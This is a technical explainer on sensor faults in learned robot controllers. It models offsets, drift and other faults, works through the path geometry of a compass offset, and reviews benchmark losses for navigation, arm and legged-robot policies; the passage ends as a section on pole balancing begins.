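# Sensor faults in learned robot controllers, and how to adapt to them without random exploration

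## What is a learned robot controller, and how do its sensors fail?

A learned robot controller is a program that learned through training, rather than from hand-written rules, how to turn a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Such controllers make four-legged robots walk, robot arms reach a target and humanoid robots dance. All of them depend on sensors, which can go wrong during use when a bracket slips, a component ages or a cable works loose. The controller then keeps computing commands from incorrect readings, and the robot wanders off course or falls over.

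### State, observation, action and reward

Consider a small wheeled robot that must cross a flat yard and stop at a charging post. Its *state*, s, consists of the facts that determine what happens next: where the robot is, which way it faces, how fast it moves, and where the obstacles are. The controller receives only an *observation*, o, the set of sensor readings at one time step: a position from radio beacons, a heading from a compass, a speed from a sensor on each wheel, and distances from a laser scanner. Ten times a second, it computes an *action*, a, which here is a forward speed and a turning rate. The learned controller is also called the *policy*, the function a = π(o) that gives an action for each observation.

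Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe the whole loop with two equations. With s, a and o for state, action and observation, they are

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t), w(t))

o(t) = h(s(t), v(t))

The function f describes the physics. It gives the next state from the current state, the action and a disturbance w, such as a gust of wind. The function h describes the sensors, and gives the readings from the state and measurement noise v. A sensor fault is a change in h, whereas a weak motor is a change in f. Much of the difficulty is that the robot records only the actions a and the readings o, which show only the combined effect of f and h.

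To train a policy by *reinforcement learning*, engineers first choose a *reward*, a number that scores each time step. For the yard robot it could be the distance by which the robot came closer to the post, minus a penalty for touching anything. The training algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

J(π) = E[ r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + … ]

where r(t) is the reward at step t, E is the average over many runs and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy is usually a neural network. The algorithm lets it drive, adds chance variation to its actions (*random exploration*, without which it would never find out what other commands do), and shifts the network's parameters toward whatever earned more.

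This takes many attempts. In *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues (2024) gave one standard algorithm 600 million time steps to learn to make a simulated four-legged robot run, and 6 million to learn to make a simulated arm reach for a point. At ten commands a second, a real robot would need almost two years to complete 600 million steps, and it would spend much of that time crashing. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control*, Kojima, Zhu and colleagues (2025) cite the risks of damaging the robot and harming people as reasons why robotics relies so heavily on simulation.

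The policy learns in a simulator, and engineers then copy it to the real robot. The period of real use that follows is called *deployment*. The network usually no longer changes during this period, and the policy is then called *frozen*. In their comparison of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees of this type of reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic", meaning that the method does not by itself ensure that the policy behaves well.

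### The formula for a faulty sensor

For most purposes a simpler version of the sensor equation is enough. The reading of a healthy sensor is

o = h(s) + noise

where h(s) is now the value that an ideal sensor would report, for the compass just the true heading, and the noise is a small random error that averages out to zero. The reading of a faulty sensor is

o′ = F(h(s)) + noise

where F is a distortion that stays in place from one time step to the next. A *sensor fault* is this lasting change in how the reading depends on the state. Random jitter that was there all along is not a fault.

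*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) explains how ISO 26262, the international standard for electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the abnormal condition, an error is the gap between the measured value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of the intended behavior. On the yard robot, a compass bracket that has turned is the fault, a heading 15° too high is the error, and a missed charging post is the failure. One does not always lead to the next. For example, a compass that is 1° off is faulty, but the robot will probably still dock.

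Eight fault models cover most of what researchers inject into simulated robots. In the formulas, n(t) stands for the noise at step t.

| Fault | Reading | On the yard robot |
|---|---|---|
| Offset (or bias) | o′(t) = h(s(t)) + b + n(t) | Compass reads 15° too high on every heading |
| Slow drift | o′(t) = h(s(t)) + b(t) + n(t), b(t) changing slowly | Compass error grows by 1° a day |
| Wrong scale | o′(t) = k · h(s(t)) + n(t) | Wheel sensor reports 0.8 m/s at a true 1 m/s |
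| Increased noise | o′(t) = h(s(t)) + c · n(t), c > 1 | Beacon position jumps about by a meter |
| Stuck value | o′(t) = q | Compass reads 40° whichever way the robot turns |
| Missing readings | no value at some steps | Scanner drops every third sweep |
| Delay | o′(t) = h(s(t−d)) + n(t−d) | Beacon position is one second old |
| Rotated or displaced mounting | o′(t) = R · h(s(t)) + p + n(t), R a rotation, p a shift | Scanner places an obstacle ahead slightly to the left |

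Some of these faults fit the formula only loosely. Drift makes F change over time, a delay applies F to an earlier state, and increased noise changes the other term rather than F.

*Fault Matters* (2019), a paper on networked sensors, gives the usual calibration formula as α + βx + η, where x is the true value, α is an offset, β is a scale factor and η is noise. An offset can come from the electronics or from a mounting that has moved. Scale errors are often there from the start, because factory calibration equalizes the gains of a sensor's axes only approximately. They also grow with wear. For example, a worn tire has a smaller radius, so software that multiplies wheel rotation by the old radius reports too high a speed. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) cites constant errors from 1.2 to 60 percent of the nominal value, so describing a fault as an offset tells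 a reader little unless its size is also given.

Drift develops slowly. *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019) defines it as a change over time in both offset and scale, and gives the example of electrochemical sensors whose scale may move by up to 5 percent a year. Heat can also cause calibration drift, and Possenti and colleagues list studies of this in automotive laser scanners and radars. Papers use these terms inconsistently. The forecasting benchmark uses "drift" for a constant offset, and the self-calibration survey allows "bias" to mean the offset, the scale error or both, so it is safer to compare formulas than names.

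Noise increases when a scanner's photodetector ages, or when degraded thermal paste lets its housing heat up, according to Possenti and colleagues. The same survey attributes interruptions in the data to connectors loosened by vibration, and misalignment to vibration of the lenses and mirrors. *Alpha* (2026), a fault-injection system for robot arms controlled by language models, attributes delays to slow communication, dropped camera frames and processes that run out of step. It simulates these delays by giving the controller an old observation from a buffer, with requested delays of about 0.6 to 1.5 seconds. A yard robot moving at half a meter per second with a one-second delay steers by a position half a meter behind its actual one.

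A stuck value may come from failed electronics, or from driver software that repeats the last reading after the sensor stops responding. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home sensors, separates faults that shut a sensor down from faults that leave it running but producing wrong data. A shutdown is easier to notice because software can test for a missing value. But a neural network needs a number in every input slot. If the software fills the gap with zero or the last reading, the policy receives a stuck value, with nothing to indicate that the real reading is missing.

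*Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation* (2025), on heavy wheeled robots, puts several of these faults into one equation for a wheel-speed sensor:

ω = (1 − ε) · ω_true + ε · ω_sat

With ε = 0 the reading is accurate. With ε = 1 the true speed no longer appears in the formula, and the sensor is stuck at ω_sat, or silent if ω_sat is zero. In between, the reading still contains the true speed in distorted form. For adaptation, whether the reading still contains the true value matters more than the physical cause of the fault. An offset, a scale error or a rotation loses no information, because anyone who knows b, k or R can compute the correct value from the wrong one. When a sensor is stuck or silent, the information has to come from elsewhere. The same paper assumes that a wheeled robot may keep operating with such a fault for a short time but has to stop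 for repair if it persists.

### Compass errors

A *compass offset* is a constant angle δ by which the reported heading differs from the true one. It is often used as an example because it is the simplest sensor fault, but only some real compass faults have this form.

Mariners have long analyzed compass error by how it changes with heading. The US Army manual *TM 55-1905-223-24-14* uses five coefficients, which amount to the formula

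error(θ) = A + B sin θ + C cos θ + D sin 2θ + E cos 2θ

for heading θ. Only A is a constant offset, and the manual's mechanical example is a compass fitted out of line with the ship. On a robot a twisted bracket does the same. So does a wrong value for magnetic declination, the angle between magnetic and geographic north, which depends on the place: a robot shipped to another country with its old setting acquires a constant δ without any damage at all.

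By contrast, a ship's permanent magnetism produces the B and C terms, a compass error that swings from one side to the other as the ship turns (National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, *Handbook of Magnetic Compass Adjustment*, 2004). *Two-Dimensional Magnetometer Calibration Using Inertial Sensors for Heading Estimation* (Sadeghi and Amiri, 2026) describes the equivalent for electronic compasses. Permanent magnets, motors and hardened steel add a constant vector to the measured field (the *hard-iron* effect), while iron frames and cables carrying alternating current distort it (the *soft-iron* effect).

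When a motor adds a magnetic field that is constant relative to the robot, the resulting compass error changes with the robot's heading. For example, suppose the horizontal part of the earth's field has strength 1 and the motor adds 0.2 in the robot's forward direction. When the robot faces north or south, the added field lies along the earth's field and the computed heading is correct. When it faces east, the sensor measures 1 to the left and 0.2 ahead, so the computed heading is 78.7° instead of 90°. When it faces west, the computed heading is 281.3° instead of 270°. Adding 11.3° to every reading would correct the heading when the robot faces east but double the error when it faces west.

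Calibrating a sensor before deployment isn't enough either, because, as Sadeghi and Amiri note, a laboratory calibration can become invalid once the magnetic surroundings change. The handbook lists shocks, welding and vibration among the things that change a ship's magnetism.

### Faults in the motors, the surroundings and tampering

An *actuation fault* leaves the readings true and changes how commands become motion. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026), which concerns a floating platform with eight thrusters, models it as

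applied command = k · u + b

where u is the command that the policy issued. A partly blocked thruster has k below 1, and a valve jammed open adds a constant b. This is the formula for scale and offset again, on the other side of the policy.

Schoepp and colleagues simulated both kinds of fault on the same robot arm. In one version, the shoulder's position sensor always read −1.5 radians, though the arm itself worked normally. In the other, the sensors were accurate, but the elbow slipped and moved 0.05 radians further than commanded each time. The experimenters knew which fault was present, but it may not be possible to tell from the robot's own data.

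Suppose that the yard robot commands 1 m/s and its wheel sensors report 0.8 m/s. Perhaps the sensors read 20 percent low and the robot really moves at 1 m/s. Or perhaps the motors have weakened and 0.8 m/s is correct. If k_a is the scale of the motors and k_s that of the sensors, then

reading = k_s · k_a · command

and the log of commands and wheel speeds contains only the product. A longer log gives a more exact value of the product and says nothing about the factors. In technical terms the two factors are not *identifiable* from these data. The distinction has consequences, since a controller that reacts by raising its command to 1.25 m/s cures the robot with weak motors and sends the other one across the yard 25 percent too fast. What would help is a reading that does not pass through the suspect sensor. After ten seconds the two robots are two meters apart, and the radio beacons can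 show it.

Changes in the surroundings are another class. Ice in the yard alters how the robot moves, and fog alters what its scanner returns, though nothing on the robot has broken. Possenti and colleagues use "fault" broadly enough to include fog, but note that in the strict ISO 26262 sense only hardware, calibration and software problems are faults. Weather falls under a separate standard, ISO 21448, which covers the limits of equipment that is working properly. *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) also lists perception, actuation and environment as separate reasons for a robot to adapt. Sensor faults and changes in the surroundings are not always easy to distinguish. A steel plate bolted to the robot disturbs its compass everywhere and counts as a sensor fault, but a steel door has the same effect for only three meters of the route, so a correction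 learned beside it would be wrong in the rest of the yard.

Deliberate tampering also needs separate treatment because an attacker looks for the error that does the most harm and can change it once the robot has adapted. Kojima and colleagues discuss attacks that alter a robot's camera image, for instance with a printed patch, to make its neural network misbehave. An accidental fault such as a loose bracket instead produces a steady error that nobody chose. Methods that estimate a steady δ and subtract it assume that no attacker is changing the error in response.

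### Why a policy does not question a reading

The policy a = π(o) maps every observation to an action and has no way to indicate that a reading is wrong. Training determined how strongly each reading influences the action. In the simulator, the compass was always accurate apart from some jitter. Parameters that made the robot steer closely by the compass got it to the post sooner and earned more reward than parameters that relied on it less, so the algorithm strengthened them.

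Ordinary simulated noise does not teach a policy to distrust a sensor. If a compass errs at random by two degrees to either side, the errors largely cancel over a few steps, so the policy still does best by following it. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) describes a humanoid dancer whose policy had trained with this kind of noise, called zero-mean noise. On the real robot, the estimate of its own position had a lasting error. The policy followed the estimate, and the robot slid sideways and, in a dance with long phases on one leg, fell. When the developers trained with lasting errors instead, the policy learned to discount the position estimate. It earned less reward in simulation (35.4 against 40.3) but performed better on the real robot.

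A sensor fault can make a learned controller fail completely. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) ran a frozen walking policy on a simulated Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. They added a constant 0.3 radians per second (about 17° per second) to the gyroscope's reading of how fast the body turns. The robot failed to walk properly in all 16 test episodes, although its legs, motors and policy had no faults.

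Machine-learning researchers would call this *distributional shift*, meaning that a system meets conditions in use that differ from those in training. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes it in a list of safety problems. A compass offset is a difficult case because the readings need not look unusual. A heading of 40° is as ordinary after the fault as before. The fault changes the relation between the reading and the true heading, and the robot cannot observe the true heading. A policy that looks at one observation at a time therefore cannot detect the fault. A policy with memory could compare the heading with the direction in which the beacon position moves, but it will learn to do so only if training included faults that made the comparison useful.

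### The problem after deployment

The robot is now working with a frozen policy and a sensor that has started to report F(h(s)), for an F unknown to the robot. *Adaptation* is any change to the policy, its inputs or its outputs that is meant to restore performance. One option is to relearn by the original method, which works in simulation. The arm of Schoepp and colleagues came close to its final performance with either fault after some 50,000 to 100,000 further time steps, depending on the algorithm. But the researchers assumed that something had already detected the fault. At ten commands a second, those steps would also take the yard robot one and a half to three hours, during which it would make random turns among people and parked cars. An operator may well forbid that and accept only the robot's normal driving or a *probe*, a short, fixed and bounded movement made to reveal the fault.

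The reward is often unavailable as well. In the simulator, the program computed it from the robot's true position, but in the yard it has only the position that the beacons report. If faulty beacons place the robot two meters too far east, a reward computed from their readings will train it to drive to a point two meters west of the post.

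## How does a fixed compass offset lead a robot astray?

The same compass offset can add a few meters to a robot's path, leave it far from its goal, or do no harm. The reason is easiest to see if a simple steering rule replaces the neural network. Suppose the yard robot stands on open ground, r₀ = 100 meters from its charging post. Ten times a second, it works out the direction to the post, turns until its compass shows that direction, and drives forward at a constant speed v. The compass reads δ = 15° too high, so when it shows the direction of the post, the robot points 15° to the left of the post.

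What happens next depends on how the robot works out where the post is.

### The robot knows its position

Suppose first that the radio beacons give the correct position. The robot then computes the right direction at every step and drives δ to the left of it. Of its speed v, the part v cos δ takes it toward the post and the part v sin δ takes it sideways. If r is the remaining distance and φ the angle through which the robot has swung around the post, then

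dr/dt = −v cos δ

dφ/dt = v sin δ / r

The distance shrinks at a steady rate, so the robot arrives after a time r₀/(v cos δ), having driven r₀/cos δ. Dividing one equation by the other gives dr/dφ = −r cot δ, and the solution is

r = r₀ · e^(−φ cot δ)

This curve is a logarithmic spiral, which meets every line to its center at the same angle. The faulty compass makes the robot unintentionally perform *constant bearing pursuit*, a motion that control engineers sometimes program. *Constant Bearing Pursuit on Branching Graphs* (2017) defines it as keeping a chosen angle between the pursuer's velocity and the line of sight to the target.

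With a 15° offset, the drive is 103.5 meters long, 3.5 percent longer than the straight line. At 60° the cosine is one half, so the drive is 200 meters, twice the straight line. At 90° the robot makes no progress toward the post and circles it endlessly at a distance of 100 meters. Beyond 90° the cosine is negative and the robot moves away from the post.

A small offset produces a spiral with hardly any turns. As the robot moves from 100 meters to 1 meter from the post, it swings around the post by tan δ · ln 100 radians, which is 71° for an offset δ of 15°. An onlooker would see a bowed path and might not suspect a fault. With an offset of 80°, the robot would make just over four full turns.

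A robot can still arrive if its heading error varies. Franz et al. (1998), in *Where did I take that snapshot*, studied robots that find their way home by comparing the current camera view with a stored one. The comparison gives a direction whose error varies. They proved that the distance keeps falling as long as the error stays below 90°, and predicted a "spiral-like trajectory". If the error never exceeds a smaller angle Δ, the path is at most r₀/cos Δ long. The motor magnet in the earlier example causes a heading error of up to 11.5°, so it lengthens the drive by at most 2.1 percent.

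### The robot works out its position from the compass

Now switch off the beacons. The robot starts from a known point and adds up its own movements, a method that navigators call *dead reckoning*. At each step it takes the distance from its wheel sensors and the direction from its compass:

new estimate = old estimate + distance driven × (unit vector along the reported heading)

Every real step has the right length but points δ to the left of the step in the estimate. The real path is therefore the estimated path turned by δ about the starting point. On the estimated path, the robot drives straight at the post and reaches it after exactly 100 meters. On the ground it also drives in a straight line, and stops where the post would stand if someone had turned the whole yard by 15° around the start. Two points at distance r₀ from the start, separated by an angle δ, lie

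2 r₀ sin(δ/2)

apart. For 15° over 100 meters this is 26 meters. Even 1° gives a miss of 1.7 meters, too much for docking, whereas with a known position the same 1° would merely lengthen the drive by 1.5 centimeters.

The robot estimates that it is at the post. Its commands, wheel readings and headings are exactly as consistent with each other as they would be without the offset, so recording more of the same data would not reveal the error.

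Underwater vehicles often navigate this way because satellite signals do not reach them. *Full Magnetometer and Gyroscope Bias Estimation using Angular Rates* (2024) compares dead reckoning with an accurate reference on a remotely operated vehicle that mapped the seafloor of Monterey Bay. With an uncalibrated magnetic sensor, the heading error was 6.21°, and the computed position was 137 meters off after 1,395 meters of travel. Calibration reduced the heading error to 0.55° and the position error to less than 2.85 meters.

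This fault was not purely a constant offset. A constant offset causes a position error that grows with the distance from the start, not the distance driven. With an offset of 6.21°, the error would reach 137 meters only about 1,265 meters from the start, and the vehicle was probably never that far away because it was driving back and forth in parallel lanes. The vehicle's own magnetism can cause errors that vary with heading and may not cancel between opposite lanes. On a second dive, in 2024, the uncalibrated heading error was much larger, at 34.19°, but the paper describes a smaller uncalibrated position error. That could happen if much of the 34° was constant.

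The error cancels completely when a robot returns to its starting point, because rotating a path about its start leaves the start in place. An outdoor experiment at the University of Sussex comes close to testing this. In *Emergent Control of Ant Learning Walks in a Mobile Robot*, Misiek, Philippides and colleagues (2026) built a wheeled robot that imitates the walks on which desert ants learn the surroundings of their nest. It took its heading from a gyroscope and an accelerometer, which measure turning and tilt but cannot find north, so the heading had an arbitrary zero, yet the robot still found its way back by dead reckoning. After 44 walks averaging 51.8 meters, it began searching for the nest an average of 2.1 meters from its true position. The search positions were centered 1.06 meters southeast of the nest, a shift that the researchers attribute to the terrain and that a constant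 heading offset could not have caused.

A fixed compass offset is harmless for a robot that uses dead reckoning only to return to its starting point, but it leads the robot astray when the goal comes from a map or from a person who says "100 meters north".

A misaligned speed sensor can have the same effect as a compass offset. Underwater vehicles measure velocity with a Doppler sonar, which is rarely mounted in line with the inertial sensors that supply the heading. An error in the assumed angle between the two rotates the computed path. *AI-Aided Advancements in Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes the result as position drift that continues throughout the mission.

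### A camera sees the goal

Suppose finally that the robot has a camera and the post is in view. The image gives the angle α between the robot's nose and the post, and the robot turns until α is zero. The robot doesn't use the compass for this, so an offset of 15° or 150° has no effect on where it turns.

The offset can also drop out when the software does use the compass. In the Sussex experiment, a neural network looked at the camera image and estimated the direction of the nest relative to the robot's body. These estimates were erratic, with an average change of 44.9° between two estimates a tenth of a second apart. The software had to average them, which requires a direction that stays the same while the robot turns. It therefore added the heading to each estimate, averaged the results, and subtracted the current heading again before steering. With a true heading θ and an offset δ, this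 amounts to

(α + θ + δ) − (θ + δ) = α

The averaging reduced the jumps to 14.09°, and a constant offset has no effect on the result.

This only works if δ is the same in both places. With the motor magnet, a remembered direction would be 22.6° off after the robot turned from east to west. The camera can also have an offset. If its bracket twists by 15°, the robot steers at a constant 15° to the line to the post and follows the same spiral as a robot with correct beacons and a faulty compass.

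### What decides the outcome

A fixed compass offset does harm when the robot combines a direction that contains the offset with one that doesn't. When the beacons work, the robot has the correct direction to the post but the wrong heading, so the two disagree at every step. The damage stays small because the robot can tell from each new beacon position where its last error has taken it. With dead reckoning, the robot's position and heading share the error, but the map does not. With a camera, the robot uses no outside direction, so this mismatch does not arise.

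| Compass offset | Correct position from beacons: distance driven | Dead reckoning: final distance from the post |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 100.02 m | 1.7 m |
| 5° | 100.4 m | 8.7 m |
| 15° | 103.5 m | 26 m |
| 30° | 115 m | 52 m |
| 60° | 200 m | 100 m |
| 90° | circles forever | 141 m |
| 120° | moves away | 173 m |

With the camera, the robot drives 100 meters and arrives in every row.

Meng, Anderson and Hirche (2015), in *Analysis of Undirected Formation Shape Control with Directional Mismatch*, prove that two robots can be led astray when their compasses disagree by a constant angle φ. Each robot measures where the other is and moves accordingly. If they only have to meet, they meet halfway, whatever φ is, because each robot uses its own compass both to measure and to move. If one has to stay a fixed distance south of the other, they disagree about which way south is. The formation then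 ends up turned by φ/2, and the pair drifts at a constant speed without stopping. For the paper's simulation, with a disagreement of 36° and a desired distance of 5 units, the formula gives a drift of about 1.5 units per second.

Occasional correct position readings can bring the robot close to the post even if the compass offset remains. Suppose the robot uses dead reckoning while it drives but receives one correct beacon position whenever it stops. Its first attempt ends 26 meters from the post. It corrects its position estimate, sets off again and misses by 6.8 meters, then by 1.8 and then by half a meter on later attempts. Each attempt multiplies the remaining distance by 2 sin(δ/2), which is less than 1 for any offset δ below 60°.

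### What the steering rule leaves out

The calculations assume open ground. On the spiral, the robot's greatest distance from the straight line is r₀ · sin δ · e^(−δ cot δ), with δ in radians. At 15° it is 9.7 meters, so the robot may hit a flower bed or a wall even though its path is only 3.5 percent longer than the straight line. A laser scanner helps because it measures obstacles relative to the robot's body, so the compass offset does not affect it. Obstacles that the robot knows only from a map are more dangerous, especially under dead reckoning, when the robot may be 26 meters from its estimated position.

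Real robots also have a minimum turning radius. The spiral's radius of curvature is r/sin δ, so it bends more sharply near the post. If the robot's tightest turn has a radius of 2 meters and the offset is 60°, it can follow the spiral only until it is 1.7 meters from the post, and then it swings wide.

Robots also don't correct their course continuously. A robot that drives straight for a distance s between corrections gets closer to the post only while its distance r from the post is greater than s/(2 cos δ). With a correction every half meter and an offset of 80°, it ends up circling 1.4 meters from the post. At exactly 90°, every straight step takes it slightly outward. Misiek and colleagues saw this kind of outward drift when they wanted their robot to spiral around the nest, and they set the angle to 77° instead of 90° to counteract it.

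Momentum lowers the limit further. The documentation of PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, lists circling in hover, spiraling outward until the drone flies away, and veering off a straight path as signs of a poorly calibrated compass. A hovering drone tilts to accelerate back toward its hold point, so an offset turns its acceleration rather than its velocity. Take a controller that pulls the drone back in proportion to its distance and brakes it in proportion to its speed. If the compass turns both corrections by δ, the hover becomes unstable once

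sin²δ / cos δ > 4ζ²

where ζ is the damping ratio, a measure of how strongly the braking suppresses swinging. For ζ = 0.7 the limit is about 65°, and for a weakly damped drone with ζ = 0.3 it is only 33°.

The example also assumes that the post doesn't move. *Broadcast Guidance of Agents in Deviated Linear Cyclic Pursuit* (2020) describes n robots that chase one another in a ring, all with the same offset. They meet at a point if the offset is below 180°/n, circle if it equals 180°/n, and spiral outward if it is somewhat larger. For ten robots, the limit is 18°, compared with 90° for the fixed post.

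The most important omission is the neural network, because a trained policy need not follow the steering rule. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with memory, trained to reach given points in simulated houses without a camera. Its inputs were the goal, its position and its heading. It reached 95.1 percent of the goals in houses that were new to it. Although it had no collision sensor, the researchers could tell from its memory, with 98 percent accuracy, whether an action had led to a collision. Apparently it had learned to recognize collisions from movements that did not match its commands.

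If such a network receives the correct position but a heading that is 15° too high, then whenever it drives forward, its position moves 15° to the left of the reported heading. This would rarely if ever have happened in training on open floor, so the network might respond as if it had collided with something and try to get around a wall that does not exist. That is a guess, but because a trained policy could react in such ways, the formula r₀/cos δ cannot be used to predict its behavior, and its losses have to be measured. Under dead reckoning, the position and heading inputs are consistent with each other, so the network would probably drive as well as it did in training and stop 26 meters from the post. With correct beacons, the mismatch between the reported heading and the direction of motion may disrupt the policy, but it equals δ, and a robot may be able to estimate it from ordinary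 driving.

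## How much do learned controllers lose when a sensor is wrong?

The closest measured fault to a compass offset is a rotated laser scanner on a simulated four-legged robot. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to steer an ANYmal robot through randomly generated obstacles to a goal 5 to 15 meters away. The policy receives a 270° laser scan in 1° steps, the goal's position relative to the robot, and its own last three actions. It chooses a direction of movement, and a separate walking controller turns that direction into joint commands.

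With healthy sensors, the robot reached the goal in 93 percent of episodes and hit something in 2 percent. Rotating the scan by a constant 15° without changing the policy lowered the success rate to 72 percent and raised the collision rate to 24 percent. These figures are averages over five separately trained policies, but the paper doesn't give the number of test episodes. Corrective feedback later raised the success rate to 82 percent.

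The remaining episodes timed out, 5 percent with the healthy scanner and 4 percent with the rotated one, so practically the whole loss came from collisions. The robot still had the correct goal position and headed there, but an obstacle two meters away appeared half a meter to one side of its true position.

A compass offset, by contrast, leaves obstacles in the right place but puts the goal in the wrong direction. It would probably cause fewer collisions and more detours, so the 24 percent figure does not apply to the yard robot.

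### Robot arms with a camera fault in mid-task

A fault can also begin partway through a task. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LIBERO-MAX*, using simulated robot arms and fourteen pretrained policies. Most of these are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Each policy attempted every task twice from the same starting state. In the second run, the simulator repeated the actions of the first until the gripper came near the object, then changed one thing, so a difference in success can be attributed to the change rather than to something earlier. There were eight kinds of change, with 1,000 pairs of runs for each.

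Two of the eight are sensor faults. In one, the camera image suddenly becomes noisy and partly blocked. This lowered the success rate of all fourteen policies by 17.3 to 67.9 percentage points, with a median drop of 27. Fast-WAM's success rate fell from 43.4 percent to 0.3 percent.

In the other, the camera moves, turns and changes its field of view. This is more like an offset, because the image stays sharp but everything in it appears in a different place. The median loss was 29 points, but X-VLA lost 55.9 and HiMem-WAM gained 0.9. A change in lighting also alters the whole image, but no policy lost more than 7.6 points from it.

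The size of the fault matters as well. Zhang and colleagues used two fixed versions of each change, and the success of the policy π0.5 differed by 35.6 points between the two camera shifts. Part of that gap may come from the tasks, which also differed between versions.

A policy can lose few percentage points and still fail at a large share of the tasks it used to complete. Over all eight changes, SmolVLA lost the fewest points, 11.0. But it had completed only 26.1 percent of the tasks without the changes, and 56.1 percent of those successes became failures. MolmoAct2 lost 13.4 points, but only 20.8 percent of its successes became failures.

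### Camera faults and sideways drift indoors

An older benchmark, *ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021), shows how much a second sensor can help. The researchers trained simulated wheeled robots to drive to given coordinates in apartments, then tested them on 1,100 episodes in 15 apartments the robots had not seen. Every robot received its correct position and heading throughout. Some also had a color camera, and others had both a color camera and an intact depth sensor, which measures distances. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot stopped within 20 centimeters of its goal.

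| Fault | Color camera only | Color camera and depth sensor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Blur from motion | 95.7 | 99.4 |
| Dim light | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| Cracked lens | 82.1 | 95.7 |
| Camera out of focus | 75.9 | 99.1 |
| Grainy image | 67.4 | 98.7 |
| Field of view halved | 42.5 | 89.1 |
| Dirt or drops on the lens | 33.6 | 98.9 |
| Robot drifts 10° to one side | 95.7 | 93.4 |
| Robot cannot turn one way | 20.6 | 20.6 |

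The last two rows are actuation faults. In the other rows, the depth sensor prevented most of the loss. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suspect that networks trained with both sensors rely much less on the color image.

Ordinary image tests did not predict how the camera faults would rank for navigation. The dirty lens was much worse for navigation than the grainy image, but a standard image-recognition network lost more accuracy with the grainy image. Its accuracy fell from 69.8 percent to 7.8 percent with the grainy image and to 19.7 percent with the dirty lens.

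The row for sideways drift is the most useful for the compass problem. A robot that points at its goal but moves 10° to one side follows the same spiral, and receives the same mismatch between its heading and its direction of motion, as a robot with correct beacons and a 10° compass offset. Yet success fell by only 3 points with the camera alone and 5 points with both sensors.

The robots took longer paths than the spiral formula predicts. In successful runs with the camera alone, the average ratio of the shortest path to the path driven fell from 0.84 to 0.80, about 5 percent, while the formula predicts a drop of 1.5 percent on open ground. Walls and furniture may explain the difference, and so may the robot's coarse 30° turns. The comparison isn't exact, because the camera's view matches the reported heading under drift but not under a compass offset.

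### Joint angles, gyroscopes and compasses

Legged robots and arms depend on sensors that measure the angle of each joint. *Contact-Constrained Lower-Limb Joint-Offset Calibration for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a simulated humanoid controlled by a frozen walking policy. With offsets of 3° in the leg joints, the robot's footsteps deviated by 1.19 meters (root mean square). Correcting the offsets reduced this to 2.7 centimeters. The robot stayed upright in all 35 trials, so a test that counted only falls would have shown no loss.

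Smaller joint errors may hardly matter. *Screw Attention* (2026) tested a learned controller for a simulated Franka arm by adding an offset to each reported joint angle, drawn anew for each episode and held constant within it. At offsets of 0.25° and 0.5°, the learned controller's success rate fell by less than 2 percentage points, while that of a conventional controller given the same readings fell by up to 6. Larger offsets sharply reduced both success rates. The small offsets are realistic for a factory-calibrated arm, whose assumed hand position is typically off by 3.3 to 8.8 millimeters, but the results at those offsets are weak evidence of how well a controller would work after a sensor has slipped.

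The loss also depends on what the policy outputs. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) explains why *absolute* joint targets are vulnerable. Suppose a policy looks at an image and commands an elbow angle of 30°, but the elbow sensor reads 4° too high. The motor stops when the reading is 30°, so the true angle is 26° and the hand misses. If the policy instead commands a *change* of 5°, the motor might move from a reading of 25° to a reading of 30°. Both readings are 4° too high, so the elbow still turns by 5°. The offset can then affect the policy only through the joint angles it receives as input.

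Gyroscope faults can be far more serious. A constant gyroscope error stopped Ziegler and colleagues' simulated Go2 from walking properly. But in *Blind Dexterity* (2026), a real humanoid walked using a policy trained without inertial sensors, which include gyroscopes. It inferred the slope of the ground from its joint angles and recovered from pushes, though less reliably than with inertial sensors. A second policy that also lacked its own previous commands as input did not recover. The robots differ, but the comparison suggests that a false gyroscope reading can do more harm than having no gyroscope would do to a policy trained without one.

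Evidence from real robots mostly shows that sensor errors occur, not how much they reduce a learned controller's performance. *AMO-HEAD* (2025) compared a hovering drone's magnetic heading with a motion-capture system in a laboratory with strong magnetic interference. The heading was at times wrong by several tens of degrees, and later had a constant offset. An error of 15° is therefore quite possible, but this drone did not have a learned controller. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) combines a learned drone controller with sensor faults, but in numerical simulation.

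*ECO* (2026) lists lasting sensor errors, such as a tilt estimate that drifts after a reset, among the factors that decide whether a humanoid policy works on the real robot. One example is the humanoid dancer that slid sideways and fell because of its position estimate. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) and *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) tested real legged robots with weakened or failed motors, but not with faulty sensors.

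### Balancing a pole with a faulty angle sensor

The same angular error can have little effect on one task and cause failure in another. The effect is easy to calculate in a standard control problem, where the controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged on top of it upright. The track extends 2.4 meters to each side of the center.

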